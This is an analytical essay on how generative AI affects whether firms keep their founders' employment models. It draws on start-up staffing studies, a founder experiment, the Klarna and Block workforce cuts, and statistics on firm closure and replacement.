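Between July 2025 and early 2026, Lovable's revenue rose fourfold and its revenue per employee rose by about 23 per cent (using the headcount of 146), so it needed 3.2 times as many people. If revenue per employee ever grew faster than revenue, the company's workforce would shrink while its sales rose. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) builds a formal model in which this happens. As AI systems get better at working together, firms in the model can first grow and then shrink, because each firm can produce more with fewer workers but can't sell unlimited amounts. Lovable's staff growth might therefore reverse one day, but that wouldn't be imprinting either, since better AI would shrink older firms in the same way.

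To learn whether Lovable keeps its founding model, we should probably track how it controls work rather than its headcount. Ontargetish describes a company without job titles, where everyone does hands-on work and an idea can go live within a day if one other person agrees. In SPEC's terms this is control by peers, which is easy with 45 colleagues who know one another. Some of SPEC's engineering firms had replaced it with formal rules. If Lovable still works this way with 450 people, when other companies of that size have titles and approval procedures, its founding will help explain why.

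### Firms with almost no employees

Some founders want to keep their companies tiny even if they could afford to hire. In May 2025 Lex, which makes an AI writing assistant, had three employees. Its founder, Nathan Baschez, told Bloomberg in an article carried by The Star that he hoped to stay at that size even if the business grew. He wanted a group small enough to agree on its aims and talk about hard things. He estimated that he spent 70 per cent of his time on engineering, and he expected to lose that time if he had more people to manage.

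Lex is a better candidate for imprinting than Lovable in one respect, because Baschez's reasons for keeping the team small concern how people work together and would still apply if the product needed more staff. In SPEC's terms, he sounds more like a commitment founder than like Hu, who recommends small teams mainly for speed. But Lex had not yet had to choose between staying small and accepting a large customer's contract that three people couldn't handle, and the article gives no revenue figures from which to judge how close it was to that choice.

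The extreme case is a company with one person. In the talk *Every company should have a Brain* (2026), Tan, the head of Y Combinator, sets out the ambition of having one person do work that once took a thousand. *AI-First Tiny Companies* leaves open whether the "one-person unicorn", a company worth at least a billion dollars with a single employee, will ever be more than a slogan. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) finds a more modest change so far, with new firms becoming more numerous and individually smaller in industries where AI can do more of the work.

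In a one-person firm, the founder is the organization, so asking whether it has kept the founder's model makes sense only once the founder hires somebody or leaves. Becker and Hvide's research on founders' deaths suggests that many very small firms wouldn't survive the founder's departure. But with AI, such a firm may leave more behind than small firms used to. Tan recommends that companies keep a written record of completed work, with instructions their AI agents can reuse. A successor would inherit those files along with the customers.

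Such files might preserve an imprint longer than people do. Ernst Abbe had to train his successors in person, while an agent can follow a founder's written instructions from its first day and keep following them after everyone has forgotten the reason for them. The files would also be much easier to change. Abbe's successors would have had to retrain a workforce, but the new owner of a one-person firm could change how every agent works the same day by deleting a paragraph.

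## Start-ups founded just before ChatGPT

Start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021 hired their first employees before ChatGPT existed, then gained access to it while they were still small. They are a useful test of how firmly a founding model holds, because they had a strong reason to reorganize within a few years of starting. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 of these firms in the United States and found that the ones most exposed to AI changed their staffing within months. Their sales and funding also improved, which seems to conflict with SPEC's finding that firms did worse after changing their founder's model.

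### How the study compared firms

The firms came from two databases that track companies likely to attract venture capital. They had a mean of 11 employees and a median of six. Gupta and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to work out each firm's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release, then estimated its exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect. If AI could affect 60 per cent of a programmer's tasks and 20 per cent of a salesperson's, a firm with five of each would have an exposure of 40 per cent.

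They then used difference-in-differences, as in the studies of founders' deaths, to compare how employment changed between mid-2021 and August 2025 at firms with different levels of exposure. They adjusted for each firm's industry, state, founding year, size and earlier growth. These results are relative, so a fall may only mean that a more exposed firm grew more slowly than a similar, less exposed one.

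Employment at a fully exposed firm fell by about 8 per cent relative to a similar firm with no exposure, and the gap appeared within two quarters. But almost no firms were fully exposed, and about nine in ten had an exposure of 50 per cent or less. Average exposure was 31 per cent according to the paper's text and 39 per cent according to its summary statistics, which would make the average fall about 2.5 or 3 per cent respectively. For a firm with 11 employees, either figure amounts to roughly a third of one job.

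The last column of this table applies the published estimates to a firm with 39 per cent exposure.

| Outcome | Average before ChatGPT | Change at full exposure | Change at 39% exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees | 10.1 | −7.5% | −3.0% |
| Staff leaving each quarter | 5.8% | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Senior staff, as a share of all staff | 59% | +1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| Code contributions | 219 | +64% | +21% |
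| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales | 17.7% | +4.4 points | +1.7 points |
| Chance of being in the top fifth for sales per employee | 16.0% | +3.3 points | +1.3 points |
| Chance of raising venture capital in a quarter | 7.9% | +1.7 points | +0.6 points |
| Total funding raised | $2.2m | +50% | +17% |

### Was ChatGPT the cause?

Early 2023 was a bad time for many start-ups, because interest rates had risen and investors were pulling back. The first version of ChatGPT could also do few jobs in full, so an effect within two quarters is surprisingly fast. Still, employment at more and less exposed firms had moved in parallel before the release. The result also held when Gupta and colleagues left out technology industries, states such as California and New York, or firms that had already raised venture capital.

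The most persuasive check compares firms where the exposed tasks are the core of people's jobs, as drafting text is for a copywriter, with firms where they are side tasks, as drafting emails is for a sales representative. Employment fell by about 14 per cent at fully exposed firms where the tasks were core. Where they were side tasks, employment seems to have risen, though that estimate is much less precise. It's hard to see why a general slump would produce this difference.

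Some of the fall in employment may come from firms closing. The study has 1,516,624 employment observations, exactly 94,789 firms times 16 quarters, so a firm that closed apparently stays in the data with no employees. If exposed firms closed more often, those closures would be counted as a fall in employment. This matters for the comparison with SPEC, whose best-known result is about firm failure. Gupta and colleagues could settle the question by reporting closures separately.

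### Who left, and which founders cut most

Hiring hardly changed, but the rate at which people left fully exposed firms rose by about a quarter. Most of those cut were junior staff and people who did hands-on work. The published figures imply that a fully exposed firm with 100 employees would lose about 5 of its 41 junior staff and 3 of its 59 senior staff.

About half of the additional leavers spent at least six months out of work, and many of the others took jobs that were lower-paid or less exposed to AI. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the additional leavers did not leave by choice.

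Employment fell much more where a founder had a technical background. At full exposure, it fell by 19 per cent if a founder had a computer science degree and by 5 per cent otherwise. It fell by 14 per cent if a founder had worked in a computing job and by 3 per cent otherwise. Neither having started a company before nor having venture capital made a clear difference.

Perhaps founders who could code saw sooner what the new tools could do. But they may also have employed more programmers, whose work early AI tools handled especially well. Two firms can have the same exposure score even if one employs programmers and the other employs writers. Comparing technical and non-technical founders who employed the same share of programmers would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, firms from the same founding years reacted very differently.

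*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 per cent of firms used AI to augment tasks, while only 2 per cent reported reducing employment because of it. This may be compatible with the start-ups' average loss of a third of a job, since a firm may simply not replace someone who leaves, and its managers may not attribute that to AI.

### Output, sales and new firms

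Exposed start-ups seem to have done more with fewer people, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 64 per cent rise in code contributions has a 95 per cent range of roughly −7 to +190 per cent, and it covers only the fifth of firms that the researchers could match to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. More contributions don't necessarily mean better software, particularly when AI makes code easy to produce.

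The sales results are more precise and cover nearly half the firms. Funding also rose, but investors in these years were eager to fund anything connected with AI. Gupta and colleagues checked that the fall in employment held without firms that described themselves as working on generative AI, and the same check would be useful for funding.

After ChatGPT's release, about 6 per cent more start-ups opened each quarter in combinations of industry and state with above-median exposure, and these new firms were about 6 per cent smaller than they would otherwise have been. Venture capital firms that had concentrated on exposed markets made about 8 per cent more first investments, but the average investment was about 12 per cent smaller. The new start-ups created roughly as many jobs as the existing ones lost, so total start-up employment hardly changed.

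Bena and colleagues found a much larger effect, with about 20 per cent more start-up formation in more exposed industries and a net gain in jobs. They compared whole industries, while Gupta and colleagues compared industries within states, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Changing staff and changing premises

SPEC measured founders' premises about employment and did not treat headcount as part of the founding model. Baron and colleagues controlled for large falls in employment when they studied turnover. If headcount were part of the model, these results would count against imprinting, because the firms were founded when growing meant hiring, and many adjusted within months of a new technology appearing.

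Suppose a software start-up with 11 employees follows SPEC's engineering model. In 2023 it dismisses a junior tester because AI can now write most of the tests. The firm has 9 per cent fewer employees, but the founder could still tell a SPEC interviewer that people stay for interesting work, that the firm hires for skills and that colleagues check one another's code.

The same dismissal could do more damage at a commitment firm, where the founder had told everyone that the company was a family. If the founder dismissed the youngest employee to save money, the other ten might conclude that the founder never meant it. How much a staffing cut changes the employment model therefore depends partly on what the founder promised.

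A firm can also change its employment model without losing anyone. If all 11 employees stay but software starts reading their messages and tracking their finished work, control has moved away from peers, and a study of headcount would not detect this change.

The pattern of departures gives some support to the idea that most firms changed their staff but kept the premises of their employment models. In SPEC, the employees who left after a change of model seem to have been mainly long-serving ones. At the start-ups exposed to AI, the employees who remained had typically been in their jobs longer than before, by about seven weeks at full exposure. However, few people at these young firms had served long, and a founder who chooses whom to dismiss can keep the veterans whether or not the firm's model changes.

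Hannan and colleagues argued that change does harm by breaking expectations, but outsiders' expectations may themselves have shifted. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers behind the start-up study, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* that people used to consider a start-up successful if it could add employees, whereas start-ups can now be "both leaner and successful". If investors no longer expect a growing payroll, a small team doesn't go against their expectations.

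These firms may also have been too young to have a settled model. Most were between one and four years old when ChatGPT appeared, while the typical SPEC firm was six at its first interview. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis on 464,877 American firms of all ages. At full exposure, employment fell by about 12 per cent at firms up to five years old. It fell by about 4 per cent at those aged six to ten and 2 per cent at those aged 11 to 25, but these two estimates could easily be due to chance. It rose by about 1 per cent at older firms, although it fell by about 3 per cent at the largest of these.

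Structural inertia theory predicts this pattern because it implies that firms become harder to change as they age. But young firms gain and lose staff quickly for many reasons, and they close more often than older ones. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a firm's age from the effect of when it was founded.

### What would show a change of premises

It is too late to interview these founders before ChatGPT appeared, but researchers could still collect their firms' old careers pages, job advertisements and staff handbooks. They could classify these along SPEC's three dimensions without knowing which firms later cut jobs, then compare them with current documents and interview people who had worked at the firms throughout.

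| Evidence | If only staffing changed | If premises changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the firm gives people to join | Much the same as in 2022 | Different, such as pay in place of close colleagues |
| New hires in jobs that AI can't do | The same kind of people as before | A different kind of people, chosen by new standards |
| Checking of work | The same people or rules | New arrangements, such as software that monitors staff |
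| People who leave voluntarily | No more than before | More, including long-serving staff whose tasks AI can't do |

The second row may be the most useful, because it separates a new attitude to hiring from the direct effect of AI. If a firm stops hiring junior programmers, AI may be doing their work, but if it also stops hiring junior staff to visit customers, the founder has probably changed his mind about hiring beginners.

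Researchers would then need to compare failure rates between firms that changed only their staffing and firms that also changed the premises of their employment model. If SPEC's findings apply, the second group should fail more often, even if both groups cut the same number of jobs. Equal failure rates would be evidence against applying those findings to firms like these.

The data also end in August 2025. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, AI became the main way to write software in the last week of that year. A founder who could keep the old employment model after losing a third of a job might not be able to keep it after losing half the team.

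### An experiment on what founders know

A firm may keep an old way of working because its people are attached to it, or because nobody there knows of a better one. *Mapping AI into Production*, the experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, tested the second possibility. The firms had joined the online AI Founder Sprint programme in September 2025, and the typical team had four people. The experiment can show whether ignorance holds founders back, but not how firmly a pre-AI model persists, because many of the firms were probably founded after ChatGPT's release.

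All the firms received AI models, about $25,000 in computing credits and other tools, and three hours of technical training a week. Only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop differed. A random half studied how other companies had rebuilt their work around AI, and the rest studied general topics such as how to identify customers. In one of the AI cases, the company Gamma had arranged its work so that a single product manager could continuously release features that once needed a whole team.

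Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarizes the results after about ten weeks. The firms that had seen the AI cases reported an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the other group. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, and nearly all of the extra tasks were internal work such as building the product. They were 11 percentage points (18 per cent) more likely to have gained paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also planned to raise about $220,000 (39.5 per cent) less from investors, while their demand for labour did not change.

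Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical firm gained much less than the average. For example, suppose two groups have 100 firms each, and 90 firms in each group earn $1,000 each. If the other ten earn $11,000 each in the first group and $29,000 each in the second, the second group has 1.9 times the total revenue, even though 90% of the firms earn the same.

The result on labour doesn't show that AI had no effect on jobs, partly because a team of four has few people to dismiss. The registered plan for what appears to be the same experiment, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also defines labour demand by the jobs that founders expected to advertise.

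### Ignorance or attachment

The experiment is good evidence that not knowing how to reorganize held founders back. Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so if founders had already known how to reorganize but didn't want to, examples from other companies should have made little difference. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that the researchers call this a search problem. Founders tend to apply AI to the task in front of them, such as drafting an email, and don't look at the whole chain of work. One field services start-up in the study rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules.

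However, Kim and colleagues planned for the workshops to explicitly encourage founders to use AI throughout the firm, as well as to inform them. Some founders may therefore have already known what was possible and needed a push. Others may have listed more uses for AI because they knew the organizers wanted to hear about them, though customers and revenue are harder to exaggerate.

Nielsen adds that the revenue gains were not limited to founders with prior technical training, whereas technical founders in the earlier study cut employment by far the most. The two results measure different outcomes, and everyone in the experiment received technical training. Being able to code may also have mattered more in 2023, because by late 2025 a founder could build software by describing it in ordinary language.

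The experiment gives little information about attachment to a founding model. Founders who sign up for an AI programme are unlikely to object to AI, and a four-person firm has few employees whose expectations a change could disappoint. A founder could also add three uses for AI without changing why people stay or how the firm hires.

In a better test, researchers would give the same case studies to firms with 50 or 100 employees and different founding models, including firms that had not asked for help with AI. A few months later, the researchers would ask the founders which ideas they remembered, had tried and had rejected. If most founders adopted the ideas once they understood them, ignorance had been the main obstacle. If commitment founders understood the ideas as well as the others but more often refused to cut junior jobs, even where cutting them would have been profitable, attachment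 to the founding model would be a better explanation.

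## Established companies that reorganized around AI

Reorganizing a company with thousands of employees upsets many more people's expectations than reorganizing a start-up of four. Two payments companies, Klarna in Sweden and Block in the United States, nevertheless shrank their workforces by more than 40 per cent, and both gave AI as a reason. Founders led both changes, and their businesses kept growing. But both companies also had ordinary reasons to cut costs, and few established companies that use AI seem to have done anything so drastic.

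### Klarna's hiring freeze

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who co-founded it in 2005, was still chief executive in September 2023, when the company stopped hiring for almost all jobs except engineering. In February 2024 Klarna announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. According to Verdict, the chatbot cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two, and staff numbers fell because Klarna didn't replace people who left.

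The year-end figures below come from Klarna's filing for its stock-market listing, as Banking Dive reported them, and the last one from Villpress.

| Date | Full-time employees | Change since the previous row |
|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | – |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% |
| November 2025 | 2,907 | −15% |

In its filing, Klarna attributed this reduction to a strategic decision to cut headcount and to "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI". But a spokesperson had told Fortune (2024) that AI did not directly explain the 2023 reduction, which makes up about 45 per cent of the total. Klarna had a strong reason to save money at the time, because its valuation had dropped from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022 (FXC Intelligence, *Klarna on track to halve its workforce with AI*).

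The chatbot probably explains little of the table, because Klarna outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024). Most of the agents whose work the chatbot took over would have been on other companies' payrolls, so any jobs they lost don't appear in Klarna's headcount. "The work of 700 agents" is also an estimate of work done, not of the number of people dismissed.

AI had also not reorganized most jobs inside the company by then. Siemiatkowski said that about 200 people used AI for their core work (Fortune, December 2024), which is roughly 6 per cent of the staff.

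Klarna's chatbot saved the company $39 million in 2024 by doing work equivalent to that of more than 800 full-time staff, according to a company filing reported by The Information. The savings were only about 1.4 per cent of the year's $2.8 billion revenue, but they exceeded Klarna's net profit of $21 million, so the company might well have made a loss without them.

### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the quality of its customer service had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

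Klarna only partly reversed course, restoring customers' access to people but not its old workforce. By November 2025, Villpress reports, the company estimated that AI was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, and its headcount was still falling.

Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, revenue rose 108 per cent while operating expenses rose 2 per cent. Revenue per employee reached $1.1 million, but revenue growth would have doubled it from its 2022 level even if nobody had left.

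On SPEC's dimensions, the clearest change was in attachment, which moved towards money. Siemiatkowski promised employees part of the gains from AI in their pay, and Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that average pay rose by nearly 60 per cent. Some of that rise may have come from lower-paid employees leaving. If a team has five engineers earning $100,000 each and five assistants earning $50,000 each, average pay is $75,000. When the assistants leave, it rises to $100,000, even though nobody has had a raise.

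Klarna's employees do not seem to have become happier, whatever they earned. Their average rating of the company on Glassdoor, an employer-review site, fell from 3.8 in 2022 to 3.0 in 2024, according to FXC Intelligence. Any tendency for unhappy employees to post more reviews presumably affected the 2022 rating too.

Klarna narrowed selection to technical skills when it hired only engineers. There is less public evidence about control. We also can't tell whether Klarna lost mainly long-serving employees, as the SPEC firms seem to have done. A company that shrinks by not replacing people doesn't choose who leaves, and those with the best offers elsewhere may leave first.

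Klarna's change therefore reduced the number of jobs, mostly because the company left vacancies unfilled and probably also because its contractors lost work. Human agents also lost control of many routine decisions about customers' queries, but nothing suggests that managers lost control of larger decisions.

### Block cuts 4,000 jobs at once

Jack Dorsey and Jim McKelvey founded Block in 2009 as Square, which helped small businesses take card payments. It later added Cash App, a service for sending, spending and borrowing money. By late 2023 the company had 13,000 employees. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.

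On 26 February 2026 Dorsey, who still ran the company, announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong and gave this reason for the cuts: "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026).

The legal filing, Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), was much vaguer. It says the cuts are meant to align the organization with its "operating model and strategic priorities", and it mentions AI only in the warnings about risk. Companies write such filings cautiously, so this is weak evidence that AI was an excuse. But Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported that others also suspected Block of "AI-washing", or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share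 price lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

Dorsey accepted part of the criticism. He said Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because it ran Square and Cash App as separate organizations, but had corrected this in 2024. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, said in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and that Block expected about $2 million in 2026.

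The last doubling follows almost automatically from the cut. Block now expects gross profit to grow by 22 per cent in 2026. If it has 40 per cent fewer employees, gross profit per employee changes by a factor of:

1.22 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.0

This shows that Block could lose 40 per cent of its staff without its gross profit falling that year. It doesn't show whether AI made this possible, because removing people the company had never needed would produce the same ratio. The earlier rise to $1 million doesn't show this either, because Block was already shrinking.

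Ahuja's better evidence is that one model for judging lending risk, which used to take a quarter to build, took a fraction of that time with AI tools. But this is a single project, and Ahuja chose it while defending the cuts.

### Dorsey and Botha's plan to replace middle management

The new employment model appeared in full only after the cuts. Dorsey wrote *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* with Roelof Botha, an investor at Sequoia, the venture-capital firm that published the essay and was an early backer of Block. They argue that companies have layers of managers because information has to travel through people. One leader can manage three to eight people, so a large organization needs many layers, and each layer slows information down.

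A company of 6,000 people needs five levels below the chief executive if every manager has six direct reports, but only three if every manager has 50.

Dorsey and Botha want software to carry the information instead. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, plans and code already exist as written records. AI would use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company, a continuously updated picture of what people are building and what is delaying them. A second model would use transaction data to describe each customer.

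An "intelligence layer" would then assemble products for particular customers. If a restaurant usually runs short of cash in January, for example, the software would detect this in December, put together a short-term loan with repayments that fit the restaurant's income, and offer it before the owner asks. No product manager would decide to create that offer. If the software couldn't assemble a useful offer because Block lacked a necessary service, that service would go on the list of things to build.

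Three jobs would remain, and Hu adapted them in her advice to start-ups. Specialists build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each take charge, perhaps for 90 days, of one problem, such as why certain merchants are leaving, and can draw on people from any team to solve it. "Player-coaches" develop other employees while still writing code or designing products. There would be no permanent middle management.

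In SPEC's terms, the largest change is in control, which would move from managers to software and to the people responsible for each problem. Selection would favour skills, since Dorsey and Botha want deep specialists and Ahuja expected to keep hiring salespeople and AI engineers. Dorsey and Botha say less about attachment, but they promise roles closer to the work and to customers, which fits SPEC's category of attachment through work. Ahuja mentions retraining, rewards and recognition.

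It is uncertain how far this departs from Square's founding model, because SPEC's researchers never interviewed Dorsey about the premises he held in 2009. If Square began as a typical engineering start-up, the plan would replace peer control with software but bring back some of the early company's informality, so part of the change could be a return to the founder's model after years of growth.

The plan reserves ethical decisions, new situations and the most dangerous choices for people, but leaves open who decides whether a situation is new. If the software offers thousands of loans a day and refers a case to people only when it classifies the case as unusual, they will miss the cases it wrongly treats as routine. Making one person responsible for lending losses could help if that person can inspect and stop the offers, but Dorsey and Botha do not say who would have that power.

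They also say Block is in the early stages of the change and expect parts of it to break. The essay is therefore better evidence of what Dorsey wants than of how Block works.

### Code, profits and a second round of cuts

Block reported in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April 2026. It also said that an AI tool called Builderbot was making 15 per cent of changes almost by itself, with people deciding only whether to release them.

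Quality apparently improved too. The rate of incidents after a code change was more than 40 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. But Block announced the cuts eight weeks into that quarter, so most of the improvement probably came before anyone left. (The company also said that the rate had kept improving since.)

A lower incident rate per change may not reduce incidents much if the company also makes more changes. Suppose 100 engineers make 1,000 changes a month and 20 of these cause incidents. After the cuts, 60 engineers each make 2.5 times as many changes, for a total of 1,500. If the incident rate falls from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, there are still 18 incidents a month. Customers would notice little difference in reliability, although the company would get 50 per cent more changes from 40 per cent fewer engineers.

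By the third quarter, Block's finances looked strong. Most of the results below come from *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). The 2025 figures for gross profit and losses are calculated from the published growth rates.

| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gross profit | $2.66bn | $3.24bn | +22% |
| Losses on transactions and loans | $0.36bn | $0.60bn | +66% |
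| Gross profit after those losses | $2.29bn | $2.64bn | +15% |
| Adjusted operating income | $0.48bn | $0.92bn | +92% |

Block calculates gross profit before deducting loan losses, so Ahuja's gross profit per employee overstates the performance of a company whose lending is growing quickly. The third row is a more cautious measure, though growth of 15 per cent is still impressive with so many fewer people.

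24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which seems too strong. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If those savings had fully arrived, they could account for about half of the $443 million increase. The savings would come from employing fewer people, whether or not AI made that possible. Adjusted income leaves out one-off costs, including $495 million in restructuring charges by September.

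Block rehired only about four people within weeks of its February layoffs, and one of them said the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (2026) found no sign of broader rehiring.

The more important departure from the plan was a second round of cuts. In February Dorsey had defended making one large cut by arguing that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. On 4 November, the day after the strong results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. According to Baller Alert, which relayed a Business Insider report, the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block did not disclose how many jobs it cut. The internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks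 but did not specifically mention AI.

SPEC's researchers argued that broken expectations cause the harm. If so, the second round of cuts could do more damage than its size suggests, because employees who survived the February cuts had reason to believe the worst was over. Voluntary departures over the following year would be the best evidence of this. The cuts in risk operations also matter because Ahuja had listed preserving compliance and risk capabilities among the principles behind the February plan. Loan losses were rising at the time, but lending was also growing fast, so the losses alone don't show that Block has too few people monitoring them.

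Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, and its plan would also take coordinating decisions away from managers. In April, people still made the final decision to release Builderbot's code, but it is unclear whether they have enough time to judge 2.5 times as many changes.

### Founders, outsiders and market value

SPEC found that growth in market value fell behind by about 5 per cent a month when existing leaders changed the employment model, and by less when an outsider did. Siemiatkowski and Dorsey both reorganized companies they had founded, so they would belong to the first group.

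Investors welcomed Block's change, at least at first. Its shares closed at $54.53 before the February announcement, according to ForkLog, and rose more than 20 per cent in after-hours trading. SmartArena's *Block* (2026) reported a price of $87.63 on 4 November, which is about 61 per cent above the pre-announcement close.

A rising share price is compatible with SPEC's finding, because SPEC compared firms that changed with similar firms that didn't. If Block had fallen behind by 5 per cent a month for eight months, its shares would be worth about 66 per cent of what they would have been without the change, which implies they would otherwise have reached about $132. That seems unlikely, but the price alone can't rule it out. Block is also far larger than SPEC's start-ups, and investors in 2026 were looking for companies that could do more with fewer people.

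Klarna's valuation is even less informative, since it collapsed before the hiring freeze. Any later recovery could come from the new model, higher revenue or a better market for technology companies.

Other large companies have reduced their management without a sweeping plan from a founder. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management. Andy Jassy, who succeeded the founder Jeff Bezos as chief executive, had complained about middle managers who wanted to "put their fingerprint on everything". Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. Both companies were trying to speed up decisions, but a company can remove managers for that reason without giving their work to AI.

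### What most established companies do

Klarna and Block became famous because they made large changes and their leaders talked about them. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of firms overall reported cutting employment because of AI. News coverage can make such cuts look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI and 20 of them cut jobs because of it. If journalists write about 15 of those 20 and 15 of the other 980, half the companies in the news will have cut jobs, compared with 2 per cent of the 1,000.

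The 2 per cent figure counts firms, so a company that dismisses 4,000 people affects it no more than one that dismisses two. It also relies on managers knowing why headcount fell. In early 2024 Klarna's spokesperson did not directly attribute the previous year's fall to AI, but the company's later filing did, so Klarna could have answered a survey either way.

Staffing records avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues found no clear effect of AI exposure on employment at firms of about Block's age. Their data suggest that established firms had mostly fitted AI into existing jobs, but the data end six months before Block's large cut.

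But headcount can't show whether a firm kept its employment model. A better survey would ask firms of different ages and sizes which decisions required a manager's approval in 2022, which still do, and whether anyone can now overrule the software that makes the other decisions.

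## How fast new firms replace old ones

A population of firms can change by conversion, when existing firms alter themselves, or by cohort replacement, when old firms close and new ones open. Nobody has measured how many established companies have really converted to AI, but official statistics show how much replacement alone could change the population. At past American rates, about half of today's firms would close within ten years. The surviving firms would still employ about 86 per cent of private-sector workers.

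### A model of replacement and conversion

Suppose the number of firms stays constant, a new firm opens whenever one closes, and every new firm is built around AI. Let d be the share of old firms that close each year, and c the share of the remaining old firms that convert. After t years, the share of firms that are old and unconverted is:

((1 − d) × (1 − c))^t

If 4 per cent of old firms close each year and none convert, 66 of every 100 are still open after ten years. If 10 per cent also convert each year, only 23 are still open and unconverted. Later failures among converted firms do not change this figure, because those firms have already left the old group.

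Many new firms are not built around AI. Bena and colleagues looked for AI-native firms, meaning those whose products depend on generative AI, among American start-ups in the database Crunchbase. Of the start-ups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8 per cent were AI-native. At that share, if 4 per cent of firms closed and were replaced each year, only about 14 of every 100 firms would be AI-native after ten years. The rest would be 66 old firms and about 20 new ones that were not AI-native. Crunchbase mainly covers innovative companies, so the AI-native share among all new businesses, including restaurants and builders, is probably much lower.

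### Why old firms close more slowly than the average

The Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics track the opening and closing of American firms with employees. Newman and Fikri report from these data that 9.0 per cent of firms closed in one year during the pandemic, and that roughly as many opened. They warn that the newest closure rate is always the least reliable, because businesses often close quietly and take time to disappear from the records. According to the Richmond Fed, new firms fell from 13.7 per cent of all firms in 1978 to 8.4 per cent in 2020.

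A 9 per cent closure rate would make old firms disappear too quickly in the model, because that average includes many new firms that fail almost at once. Three cafés that occupy the same shop in four years may add three closures to the statistics, while the bakery next door, open since 1990, adds none. *What Matters More*, a Census Bureau paper, therefore separates the closure rate of all existing businesses from the survival rate of businesses that opened at the same time.

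The best-known group used to track business survival is the 569,419 American establishments that opened in the year to March 1994. An establishment is a single place of business, so a chain closing one shop counts as a closure even if the firm continues. The survival figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) and an earlier Bureau report (2010). The last column is calculated from those figures.

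| Period after opening | Still open at the end | Average closure rate per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| First year | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Years 2 to 15 | 26% | 7.7% |
| Years 16 to 23 | 18.0% | 4.5% |

The 4 per cent in the first example was therefore about right for businesses that have lasted fifteen years. A more recent group, the businesses that opened in the year to March 2013, also lost 20.4 per cent in the first year, and 34.7 per cent were still open after ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

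Suppose a town has 400 young firms and 600 old ones. In one year, 63 of the young firms and 27 of the old ones close. The overall closure rate is 9 per cent, but only 4.5 per cent of the old firms have closed. The young firms that survive will become less likely to close as they age, so the group of 1,000 will shrink more slowly each year.

We can check this against the ages of real firms. Hathaway and Litan (2016) found that 34 per cent of American firms in 2011 were at least 16 years old. If 9 per cent of existing firms had closed every year, only about 22 per cent would have been that old in a population of constant size. The actual share corresponds to a closure rate of about 6.5 per cent a year. This estimate is rough because closure rates varied over the period, but it describes the whole population of firms better than the yearly average does.

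### Counting jobs instead of firms

Most firms are small, and a few large ones employ many people. According to Akbar Sadeghi of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 424,567 new firms opened in the United States in the year to March 2019, with an average of four employees each, or about 1.7 million in total. Seventeen companies with 100,000 employees each would employ as many people, so if they changed their employment models, they would affect as many jobs as a year of start-ups.

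Sadeghi also gives each age group's share of private-sector jobs in March 2019.

| Age of firm | Share of jobs |
|---|---:|
| Less than 1 year | 1.4% |
| 1 to 4 years | 5.8% |
| 5 to 9 years | 6.5% |
| 10 years or more | 86.4% |

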